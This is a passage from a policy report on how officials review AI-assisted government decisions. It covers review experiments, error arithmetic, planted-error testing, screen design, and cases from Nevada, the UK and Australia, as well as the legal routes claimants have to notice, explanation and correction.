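The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to give back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

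A group of 460 professionals chose without help. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw them from a "generic" model, which used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

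The warning made no measurable difference. The professionals followed both models to the same small extent. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model's recommendation.

The biased generic model still changed who got picked. Professionals without help tended to favour women. With the fair model this tendency disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model did not remove nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with or without a model.

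The Commission has accurately described these results in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues call the pattern "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. This reluctance should not reassure a department, because reviewers can disagree with a system much of the time and still shift their decisions toward its advice, and a small shift across thousands of decisions affects many people.

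The experiment is a limited guide to decisions about benefits or asylum. The jobs and loans were artificial, and everything known about each applicant was on the screen, so nobody could have found a mistake by opening a file. The models also produced grades, not text. In follow-up interviews, however, 13 of the professionals described pressures that officials would recognise. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

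Together, the studies support neither the claim that reviewers are always useless nor the assistance view's assumption that a trained official will correct errors. A department therefore has to find out how its own staff perform with its own tool.

### How many errors survive

The number of wrong outputs that get through review depends on three quantities:

errors that survive = cases × error rate × (1 − share caught)

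If an assistant handles 10,000 cases and makes a material error in 10% of them, officials receive 1,000 wrong outputs. If they catch 60% of those, they miss 400. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Cases | Error rate | Share caught | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 60% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 60% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 20% | 400 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 1,000 |

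In the third row, the supplier has halved the assistant's error rate, but officials have come to trust the assistant and check less, so as many people get wrong decisions as before. This is a real danger, and the department's accuracy figures would show only the improvement.

The share of errors caught is the product of three shares: the share of errors that reach a reviewer, the share of those she notices, and the share of those she then corrects. If every output reaches a reviewer, she notices 75% of the errors, and she corrects 80% of the ones she notices, the share caught is 1 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. The result can't be higher than the lowest of the three shares, so even an expert reviewer catches nothing in outputs that nobody sends her or that she has no power to change.

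Reviewers also introduce errors by changing outputs that were right. If officials wrongly alter 2% of the 9,000 correct outputs in the first row of the table, they add 180 errors to the 400 left uncorrected. The Commission's experiment suggests that this can happen in practice, since its professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

### Planted errors

A department can measure the assistant's error rate by having experts compare a random sample of its outputs with the source records. To measure the share of errors that officials catch, the department needs outputs it knows are wrong, which are easiest to get by adding errors deliberately. Staff take an accurate summary, introduce a mistake, such as deleting "but with pain on most days", and mix the altered summary in with ordinary work. They then count how many of these planted errors the officials find.

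Suppose officials catch 120 of 200 errors. The estimated share caught is 60%, and by Wilson's method the true share is probably between 53% and 67%. With 1,000 wrong outputs a year, officials would probably miss about 330 to 470.

The estimate depends on which errors are planted. If officials catch 90% of invented facts but only 20% of omissions, a test with equal numbers of each will give an estimate of 55%. In the hospital summaries that Kahl and colleagues studied, omissions outnumbered inventions by 46 to 5. With that mix, officials would catch about 27% of errors, roughly half the test's estimate.

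Planted errors also need to be rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Officials who come across a planted error every morning will look harder than usual. Airports face the same problem when they test screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage, as they have long done.

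A planted error must never reach a real decision. The safest method is to use closed cases in a separate exercise, although officials who know they are being tested will take more care than usual. If the department plants errors in live work, the software has to reveal the error and restore the original text before the official can issue the decision. Staff should know that the department plants errors and that it does so to test the system. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, officials will learn to look for planted errors and may neglect everything else.

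### Why a low override rate proves little

Counting overrides takes none of this effort, so departments may treat a low number as good news. For example, three offices might each handle 10,000 suggestions and override 200 of them, or 2%.

- In the first office the assistant was wrong 200 times, and officials corrected every error.
- In the second it was wrong 2,000 times. Officials corrected 200 errors and let 1,800 through.
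- In the third it was wrong 200 times, but officials overrode 200 sound suggestions and missed all the errors.

Offices can have the same 2% override rate for different reasons, so the rate alone doesn't show whether officials are deferring blindly or the assistant's advice is accurate. A high rate is no more conclusive, because officials may be rejecting good advice. A sudden change can still be a reason to investigate, for instance if overrides halve in the month after managers raise targets.

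### Putting the evidence before the suggestion

Some designs try to get the official to think before the assistant influences her. The simplest is to make her record a provisional view first. If she has entered 12 points before the assistant's 8 appears, the disagreement is visible and she has to resolve it. If she had seen the 8 first, she might never have considered 12.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people who answered questions about nutrition with an AI system's help. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The participants were not officials and little was at stake, so the size of the effect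 may differ in government decisions.

To record a provisional view, the official first has to read the evidence, which takes time. This step therefore suits suggested scores and outcomes, where the assistant can still save time on drafting. It makes little sense for summaries, because an official who has already read the file barely needs one.

Another design shows the source passage next to each statement, so the official does not have to open a link. Like the links, it does not reveal omissions. It takes the software developer little work, but it gives the official more to read, and she may start skipping the passages after finding for a few weeks that they support the statements.

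People may not act on the basis for an output even when they can see it. The screen in the Commission's experiment listed each applicant's characteristics with the model's grade for each characteristic. Professionals using the generic model could see it marking women down, yet they followed it as often as others followed the fair model. The screen explained a grade rather than presenting evidence for a statement, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of showing source passages.

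The third design leaves some boxes empty for the official to fill in. The boxes should follow the legal test. For PIP mobility, the official would enter how far the claimant can walk, to what standard, on how many days, how often she can repeat it, and how long it takes. An official who has read only "can walk 50 metres" can fill in the first box but not the others, and has to go back to the file. This design is the best of the three at exposing omissions, because the law determines which boxes appear, whatever the summary contains.

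None of the experiments described above tested these boxes, and officials under pressure may fill them with stock phrases. If the boxes add two minutes to each case, 10,000 cases will take the department about 333 more hours. A trial would show whether the boxes help officials catch enough omissions to justify that time. Officials would review cases with planted omissions, half of them on the old screen and half on the new one.

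### Nevada's drafted rulings

Nevada has planned almost the reverse. People who are denied unemployment benefits there can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and issues a written decision. In 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for a tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents, checks the law, and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. Gizmodo reported at the time that officials expected the tool to cut the time needed to write some decisions from several hours to five minutes, and that at least one referee would review every recommendation.

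In its case for the tool, published by NASCIO (2025), an association of American states' technology chiefs, the department argues that delay harms people who are waiting for money. It also expects the tool to make decisions more consistent and give referees more time for analysis and difficult points of law. These are serious benefits. A referee who has just conducted the hearing is also well placed to notice if the draft misstates what a witness said.

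Progress was slower than the state had hoped. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch was still weeks away. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong state law and had failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both faults. The state had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million budget.

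The contract required the tool to produce a ruling that state workers judged correct in 90% of cases, though the department wanted to do somewhat better. At 90%, referees would receive 1,000 wrong drafts in every 10,000 appeals. If they caught 60% of them, 400 people or employers would still get a wrong ruling. The target applies only to the tool's drafts, so the department could meet it without knowing how many wrong drafts get past the referees.

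The department says review adds 10 to 30 minutes to each case. With five minutes for the draft, an appeal would take 15 to 35 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without the tool. The quickest cases might therefore take longer. Nearly all the time savings would come from complicated appeals, where a referee has the most to check and would have half an hour to do it.

A referee who disagrees with the tool's finished ruling has to write a new one instead of just signing the draft. Nevada could instead have the referee enter the key findings and the result after the hearing, then have the tool draft the ruling from those, which would keep most of the time savings.

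### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

Even when a reviewer notices an error, some systems make correcting it harder than letting it pass. In immigration enforcement, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which is not a language model. The department told the ICO that IPIC applies business rules, which include or exclude certain conditions, to recommend the next immigration action for officials to consider.

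In November 2024 the Guardian described the tool's training manuals, which the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but they could accept one by clicking a button, with no explanation. Privacy International quotes a representative of people affected by the tool as saying that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving reasons, including for people in immigration detention.

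In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic tags. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so some decisions may legally count as solely automated. The group has not announced a ruling from the regulator.

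The department has an understandable reason to ask officials to explain rejections, since the explanations help its developers find where the rules go wrong. But an official with 30 cases left that afternoon also learns that agreeing is quicker. Allegheny's hotline staff still disagreed with plainly wrong scores despite a similar obstacle. Officials are less likely to do so in borderline cases, where having to fill in an extra form could easily decide whether they agree.

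The remedy is for the review screen to ask for one sentence on the evidence that decided the point, whether the official accepts or rejects the assistant's answer. Writing a sentence takes longer than clicking to accept. If it takes 30 seconds, 10,000 acceptances take about 83 hours. Some officials will paste in the same sentence each time, but an auditor can easily search for that.

### Australian assessors who could not override

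Australia went further and removed the reviewer's power to change the result. A trained assessor visits or telephones older people who want government-funded care at home, and enters details of their health and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm, again not a language model, then assigns a funding level. Liao, a writer for the website Aged Care Guide, explains that the assessor cannot change that level even if she judges it clinically wrong. Early official guidance had promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before the tool went live.

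The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government made this decision before its 2024–25 budget, and that it took effect on 1 November 2025. In the formula for surviving errors, the share caught by the assessor fell to zero that day, because she cannot correct mistakes, even though she may notice all of them from having met the person.

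The government's position has some logic, since the Commission's experiment found that reviewers use overrides partly to follow their own preferences, and two people with the same needs should get the same funding whoever assesses them. But a fixed rule treats everyone with the same form entries the same way, including people whose circumstances the form does not capture. A department worried about erratic overrides could still allow them, and review how they are used.

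Complaints about the tool followed, and Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the industry body Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many assessments these examples came from. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in April 2026, but HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that it covered the complaints and not the algorithm itself.

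By early July the Senate had passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill would let an assessor overturn a result that she thinks understates a person's needs or priority, but not one that overstates them. It must also pass the lower house to become law. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a separate form of human oversight for contested decisions, to be worked out over the Australian winter. The opposition replied that only legislation would guarantee it.

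Oversight limited to contested decisions would be a weaker safeguard than letting the assessor override the level. It would depend on a frail person or her family realising that the level was wrong and objecting, even though the assessor had known this since the day of the visit.

### Choosing which outputs get checked

No department can check every output closely, so many would like the software to identify its own doubtful outputs. This is sensible because if most errors are in a third of the outputs, reviewers can focus on that third. Official British guidance in the AI Insights series describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers.

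In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) found that such a rule can stop working when developers make an ordinary change to the software. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with human coders' labels. She analysed eight versions of the instructions. One, for example, asked only for a label, while another asked the model to reason step by step first. The model agreed with the human coders about equally often under all eight versions, on between 68.2% and 70.3% of questions.

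Yorke then applied one review rule to all eight versions. The rule flagged any answer in which the model had given a selected word a probability below 0.99. It flagged 36.0% of answers with the standard instructions and 0.9% with step-by-step reasoning. The highest share for any version was 41.0%.

By her figures, the standard version made about 365 errors, if a label that differs from the human coding counts as an error. Of the answers that the rule did not flag, 83.6% were right, so about 126 errors escaped review. Perfect reviewers could therefore have caught around 65% of the errors by checking 36% of the answers. With step-by-step reasoning, the model made about 378 errors and the rule flagged only about 11 answers, so even perfect reviewers could have caught no more than 3% of the errors.

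Part of the cause is technical. When the model reasons before it answers, the probability that Yorke's procedure picks up may belong to a word in the reasoning rather than to the final label, so a better procedure might give better results. Yorke also did not test reviewers, and sorting questions into topics is simpler than summarising a file. But a department could make this kind of change to improve its answers, and reviewers would notice only that their queue had become shorter.

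Disagreement between versions is another signal of error. The eight versions gave conflicting labels to 24.3% of the questions, and those questions included a little under half of the standard version's errors. A department could run an assistant several times and send the questions with conflicting answers to a reviewer. It would pay for every extra run, and would still miss the 191 questions on which all eight versions agreed with one another but not with the human coders.

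Marking uncertain passages on the official's own screen has the same weakness and one more. If the software highlights three doubtful statements, she will give the rest less attention. The software also cannot highlight a missing fact. Highlighting is therefore safest as an addition to normal review, and every department that relies on flags should also check a random sample of the unflagged outputs. The sample shows how many errors the flags are missing, and would reveal within weeks a collapse like the one in Yorke's experiment.

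### Time and second readers

These screen designs can help only if the official has time to use them. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). In a seven-hour day with no breaks between cases, a Nevada referee could review 42 drafts at 10 minutes each or 14 at 30 minutes each. A manager who sets a target of 40 drafts a day in effect limits how carefully referees can read, whatever guidance they receive.

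A department can set a daily limit on each reviewer's caseload by timing careful reviews of typical cases and dividing the working day by the time a review takes. It should repeat the planted-error test at different caseloads, because the share of errors caught probably falls well before reviewers complain about their workload. Halving the caseload doubles the number of reviewers needed, and people wait longer for decisions if the department cannot hire them.

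Adding a second reviewer helps less when both tend to miss the same errors. Reviewers are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. If two reviewers each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%, and the 400 errors remaining in the example would fall to 160. Suppose instead that half the errors are obvious and every reviewer catches them, while the other half are hidden and each reviewer catches only 20% of them. One reviewer still catches 60% overall, but two catch only 68%, and 320 errors remain.

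A second reader is more useful if she works from the source record without seeing the summary or the first reader's conclusion. Otherwise she may assume that her colleague has checked. A second independent reading doubles the work, so a department might reserve it for decisions where an error would be serious and hard to reverse, such as refusing asylum or closing a referral about a risk to children. The Home Office's specialists disagreed about many of the asylum summaries they reviewed twice, so a department also needs a rule for cases where two readers reach different conclusions.

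### A screen for the walking case

The screen in this example combines several of these features. It shows passages from the file first and the assistant's own words later.

| Step | What the screen shows | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every passage about walking, in full, including page 37: "can walk 50 metres but with pain on most days" | Reads them, and opens the page if she wants the context |
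| 2 | Empty boxes for distance, standard, frequency, repetition and time | Enters her findings, and marks anything the file does not answer |
| 3 | The list of PIP descriptors | Chooses a provisional score |
| 4 | The assistant's statement, "can walk 50 metres", and its suggested 8 points, beside the passage and her own entries | Compares them |
| 5 | Three buttons of equal size: accept, change, and get more information | Picks one and writes a sentence giving the evidence for it |

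The official comes to the claimant's pain at step 1 and cannot leave it out at step 2 without ignoring two of the boxes. The screen has a third button because the file may not show how far the claimant can walk before the pain becomes unacceptable. With only "accept" and "change", the official would have to guess, even though a phone call to the claimant might settle whether the score is 8 or 12.

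The tool that gathers the passages can miss one. If it misses page 37, the frequency box shows "no passage found", and the official has to search the file or ask. The risk is greater if the tool finds a different passage about frequency, because then nothing looks missing. To measure that risk, the department could have officials review some closed claims with a relevant passage left off the screen, and count how many find it.

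If the longer screen adds five minutes to each claim, 10,000 claims take an extra 833 hours, or roughly half of one official's working year.

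## How an affected person can challenge an AI-assisted decision

When an official misses an assistant's error, the person harmed by it may be the only one who can still notice it. To challenge the decision, she has to find out what the assistant wrote and then persuade somebody to review the decision. The table lists the steps in order, with what each requires from the provenance log.

| Step | What the person does | What she needs from the log |
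|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learns that an assistant worked on her case | The name of the tool and what it did |
| Sight | Reads the summary or suggestion | The exact text the official saw |
| Correction | Points out mistakes before the decision | The source link for each statement, so that she can cite the page |
| Reasons | Learns why the decision went as it did | The official's findings and her response to the output |
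| Reconsideration | Asks a different official to decide again | The source documents, stored separately from the output |
| Tribunal or court | Asks a judge to decide or review the case | The instruction, the pages opened, the edits and the times |
| Repair | Benefits when the department fixes the fault, even if she never complained | The instruction and model version, so that the department can find every affected case |

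A British benefit claimant has good rights to reconsideration and appeal, but much weaker rights to learn about the AI assistant and see its work. She may therefore have to dispute a result without knowing what caused it.

### The dispute over notice

The Home Office does not tell asylum seekers that software has summarised their interviews, and Open Rights Group found in October 2026 that this had not changed. The department says this is because the summary is only an aid and officials must still review the full transcript.

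There is some case for not sending claimants the AI assistant's summary. Officials have always made private notes on files without sending them to claimants. The claimant's evidence is the transcript, which they can check and correct. If the official reads the whole transcript, disputing the summary would waste time.

A claimant cannot correct a summary that he does not know exists, and being able to correct the transcript does not help if the transcript is accurate. Suppose the summary says "He has never been arrested" but leaves out the police visits to his uncle's house. The transcript mentions the visits, so he has no reason to write in about them.

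The barristers instructed by the Open Rights Group think that fairness gives asylum seekers a common-law right to know that the department is using AI on their claims and how, and to see the output. They consider the argument strongest for interview summaries, because the text is sensitive and the claimant is well placed to correct it. They draw on earlier disclosure cases, including *Eisai v NICE* (2008), in which a health body gave a drug company only a read-only copy of the economic model used to assess its medicine. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working copy so that the company could test the model. A court would have to extend that principle to cover AI-generated summaries.

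The government's AI Playbook also supports notice, because it requires departments to make people aware of an AI system and its function so that they can contest it. The Home Office could answer that this passage concerns people who use a service directly, and that an asylum seeker never uses the summary tool, but that is a narrow reading of guidance about redress.

The department's position is also weak because a claimant has a strong case for seeing the summary if it influences the decision, and if it doesn't, his correction will take the official a minute and change nothing. The department could tell claimants about the summary in one sentence of the interview letter. Sending out every summary would take more work, because many claimants would need a translation and some would dispute trivial wording, but the department could send each summary with the transcript and take corrections to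 both at once.

### Visibility without a right to challenge

Governments often publish information about their AI systems without giving anyone a way to contest the results. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a rule can provide. "Procedural visibility" means that the state knows which systems it runs, who is responsible for them, and how they were reviewed. "Public contestability" means that an affected person can learn that AI influenced a decision about her, challenge it, and see it corrected.

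The title borrows two Sanskrit words for justice from the economist Amartya Sen. *Niti* is about having proper rules and organisations in place, while *nyaya* is about how people's lives actually turn out under them. The researchers read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to notify a claimant, it has broken an internal rule that she cannot enforce.

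Since December 2020, US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum also required them to provide notice, human review, appeal and a chance to opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the requirements for lists, appeal and human oversight, but dropped those for notice and the opt-out. An American may therefore have a right to appeal an AI-assisted decision even though no federal rule requires the agency to tell them it used AI.

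Gaikwad and colleagues suggest asking of any rule who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct it. For the asylum summaries, the Home Office can at least partly answer the first two questions, because it knows whose interviews it summarises and checks some of the results. A refused claimant can appeal against the refusal but has no procedure for disputing the summary. The tools are also hard for outsiders to see, because the department had still not added them to the government's public register by October 2026.

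The framework helps find gaps in written rules, but the study does not measure whether people with enforceable rights get more errors corrected.

Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to inform people when they use a high-risk system from the Act's main list to make, or help make, decisions about them. The duty therefore applies even when an official is involved in the decision. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, the duty has a grace period and now starts on 2 December 2027.

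### What freedom of information requests can reveal

Someone who suspects that an official used AI can make a freedom of information request. Tom Elsbury, whose business specialises in tax relief for research and development, sent one to HMRC, the UK tax authority, in December 2023. He asked how the team that checks claims for this relief used large language models. Companies had shown him HMRC letters with American spellings and long dashes, and some of the letters did not fit the facts of the claim.

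HMRC twice replied that it held the information but would not release it, because disclosure could harm tax collection. After Elsbury complained to the Information Commissioner, HMRC changed its answer, refusing to confirm or deny that it held the information. The Commissioner accepted this, but Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and won (*Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*, 2025).

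The panel called HMRC's reversal "untenable" because HMRC had already confirmed that it held the information. It also found that the Commissioner had given too much weight to an unproven risk of fraud and too little to transparency. It thought HMRC's silence was feeding suspicion that officials were using AI without permission, which could put honest companies off claiming. The panel also found that HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI, but nobody had challenged Elsbury's evidence on this because the Commissioner did not attend.

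The ruling required HMRC to state whether it held the information in each part of the request, and then either supply it or give its grounds for refusing. Some reports described the ruling as an order to disclose whether HMRC used AI, which would have been broader. It does not require HMRC to tell individual taxpayers that software helped to write the letters they receive.

Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of 'cover-up' over staff's unauthorised use of AI* reports that HMRC then said its research and development compliance team did not use generative AI, which it had not approved for letters to taxpayers. Advisers said individual caseworkers had used it anyway in 2023, and one source told the Financial Times that HMRC had disciplined "a number of people". If that is right, HMRC's statement about its official practice would not help a company whose letter came from an unapproved chatbot,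 and a log of approved tools would not contain the letter.

The Home Office has been more successful at withholding information. In December 2025 the ICO let it withhold every data protection impact assessment for a separate facial matching project because the policy was still in development. The ICO's June 2026 ruling on the evaluation of the asylum pilots relied partly on the same reason. Open Rights Group reports that the department has released the asylum tools' impact assessments only with redactions.

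A new freedom of information request might do better. As the First-tier Tribunal explained in Elsbury's case, the public interest has to be judged as it stood when the authority refused the request. The summary tool has been in routine use since April 2026, so it is harder to argue that the policy is still taking shape. A claimant can use freedom of information to learn about the system in general, but she has to use data protection law to get the text about her own case.

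### Seeing and correcting the summary

Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the UK GDPR and have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16. These rights apply even if an official made the decision. A summary of someone's interview or medical file is almost certainly personal data.

Article 16 also lets her complete data that is incomplete for its purpose, if necessary by adding a statement. This is useful when a record leaves out relevant facts. The DWP could hardly call "can walk 50 metres" complete for a decision that depends on pain and frequency, even if it could argue that the phrase is accurate.

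The law is less clear on a suggested score. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal notes that set out their details and analysed their cases. The EU's Court of Justice held that the details were personal data but the legal analysis was not, and that the authority could supply the details in another form instead of copying the document. A department that followed this approach could send a claimant a list of facts about her but withhold the summary, so she could not tell which facts the official had not seen. Later case law has read "personal data" more broadly, so a claimant would have a fair argument for the full text.

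The Home Office can refuse some requests under an exemption for immigration control, but only if answering them would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The barristers cannot see how letting a claimant correct a summary would prejudice it.

Timing is a greater obstacle, because an organisation normally has a month to answer a request and the official need not postpone her decision in the meantime. Correcting the data after the decision does not change the decision. For the person to correct the text beforehand, the authority has to send it without waiting for a request and allow time for a reply. The Disclosure and Barring Service could do this by adding any AI summary to the information it already sends to people it is minded to bar.

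### Getting an explanation

After the decision, the person needs reasons she can compare with the file. If the decision was solely automated, the organisation must tell her about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added.

The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) interprets these safeguards generously. The organisation has to explain the particular decision, including the factors that contributed to it, and cannot just repeat a general privacy notice. Its system should keep an audit trail of the key decision points. A suitably trained reviewer should have the original facts, any new evidence and the power to change the result. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and up to two more for complex requests.

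The ICO distinguishes between human intervention, which a person can demand after a decision, and human involvement beforehand, which takes the decision outside Article 22C. While Parliament was considering the legislation, delli Santi (2025) recommended extending the rights to partly automated decisions in *The Data Use and Access Bill*, a briefing for Open Rights Group. The Public Law Project warned in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill could miss a chance to improve and clarify the safeguards. Parliament kept the rights limited to solely automated decisions.

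A PIP claimant can already make her case and have a person review the decision through reconsideration and appeal, so she mainly lacks information. An asylum seeker with a right of appeal is in a similar position.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. She asked the credit agency how it had assessed her, and it cited trade secrecy. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or an account of every step would not, because she could not understand them. If the agency thought an explanation would reveal a trade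 secret, it had to give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

The words "actually applied" matter for language models, which can give plausible explanations unrelated to how they produced their output. In the walking case, a proper explanation would be that the instruction asked for distance and walking aids, that the summary left out pain, and that pain could have changed the score. The department could write this from the log. But the judgment concerns decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. If an official signed the decision, the claimant would have to show that the official drew strongly on the output, as lenders did in *SCHUFA*. The judgment also came too late to bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

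*Article 86* of the EU AI Act avoids this difficulty. It gives a person the right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if an official made the decision. The right applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system on the Act's list, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

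The article still has gaps. An asylum agency could deny that it based a refusal on a summary, or classify its summariser as a preparatory tool that is not high-risk. A claimant who gets an explanation also has no right to a correction under this article.

It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* identifies as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. But the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk is among those postponed to 2 December 2027, and an authority could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until then. Claimants should probably not count on it before that date. The exemption for older systems could delay it further,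 in some public bodies until August 2030.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to tell clients that an automated system is involved, explain how and why they reached a decision, and inform clients of any recourse. The details depend on the system's impact level. The directive does not create a new appeal, so clients have only the recourse their programme already offers, which may be limited to judicial review.

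Canadian judges have not always examined the software's role. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit objected that officers used a program called Chinook to process applications. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the input but found that an officer had made the decision, and the judge considered only whether that decision was reasonable on the record. That test is workable if the record includes the evidence the software left out. An applicant who never sees the software's output will struggle to show that it misled the officer.

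| Right | What it gives the person | Does it apply if an official made the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information, representations, human review and contest | No, if the official was meaningfully involved |
| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 16 | A copy of her data, and correction or completion of it | Yes, with exemptions |
| EU GDPR, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An explanation of the procedure actually applied | Only if the decision still counts as automated |
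| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system was used | Yes, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role | Yes, if the decision rests on a high-risk system's output |
| Canadian directive | Notice, an explanation and details of existing recourse | Yes |
| Reconsideration and appeal | A fresh decision | Yes, where legislation provides them |

### A second decision from the original file

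A Personal Independence Payment (PIP) claimant normally has one month from the decision to ask for a second official to reconsider it. How much the reconsideration helps depends on what that official reads.

The reviewer, like any second reader, should first examine the source record alone, then compare her findings with the earlier output to find out why the first decision went wrong. Under the ICO's draft guidance on human intervention, she would receive the original facts, but the guidance does not tell organisations to withhold the earlier output until she has reached a view. Organisations could add that rule without new legislation.

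The department would have to store the claimant's evidence so that someone can open it without seeing the summary. If it is short of staff, it might limit the full second reading to cases where an assistant summarised the evidence and the claimant disputes a fact.

If the claimant then appeals, the tribunal may not need to see the summary, since it can read the page about pain and question her directly. The log matters more in judicial review and in cases about the system itself, where a claimant needs the output and the record of pages opened.

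### How often challenge corrects errors

Few people appeal, but many who do win. The DWP told Parliament in 2021 that claimants had appealed about 9%, and tribunals had overturned about 5%, of all PIP decisions made after an assessment since 2013. In recent years claimants have won roughly two-thirds of PIP appeals that reached a hearing. Judges allowed roughly half of asylum appeals in 2024.

Neither the 5% nor the two-thirds is an error rate, though ministers can cite the first to suggest that nearly all decisions are right, and campaigners can cite the second to suggest that most are wrong. People with strong cases and good advisers are more likely to appeal, and a tribunal may reach a different result because it heard the claimant in person or received new evidence. Nobody knows how many of the people who did not appeal would have won. If 15% of all decisions had been wrong, for example,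 overturning 5% would have corrected at most a third of them.

The arithmetic for errors that get past reviewers can include this stage. For errors that harm the person:

errors left = errors that survive review × (1 − chance she learns of the error × chance she then challenges × chance she then wins)

The earlier example had 10,000 cases and 400 errors that remained after review. Suppose all 400 errors harm the person concerned. The chances in this table are invented.

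| Situation | Learns | Challenges | Wins | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 25% | 40% | 70% | 28 | 372 |
| Notice and a copy of the summary | 80% | 40% | 70% | 90 | 310 |
| The same, with free advice and review from the original file | 80% | 60% | 80% | 154 | 246 |

Even in the best row, most errors go uncorrected. Although 70% of challenges succeed, only 7% of the wronged people in this example get a correction without notice. Notice more than triples that share, provided that people read the summary and recognise what is missing.

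None of this helps with errors in the person's favour, such as overpayments, which the department has to find by sampling.

Correcting errors earlier also saves money. The barristers cite a report in The Times that an asylum appeal costs about £4,000, so avoiding 100 appeals would save about £400,000. The Home Office's costs for translating summaries and answering corrections would reduce this saving.

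Individual challenges are much better at revealing a shared fault than at correcting every case. Suppose one bad instruction harms 40 people, each with an independent 7% chance of winning a correction. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.93⁴⁰, or about 95%. The department will therefore probably receive the evidence it needs to help the others, but someone has to ask why the successful claimant's original decision was wrong.

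### Robodebt and the cases nobody reopened

The Australian government failed to ask that question during Robodebt, a scheme to recover alleged overpayments of benefits. The scheme used no language model. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If a person did not supply other evidence, it often divided the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

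Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. She then appeared to owe money for benefits she had been entitled to. To disprove the debt, she might have needed payslips from an employer she had left years before.

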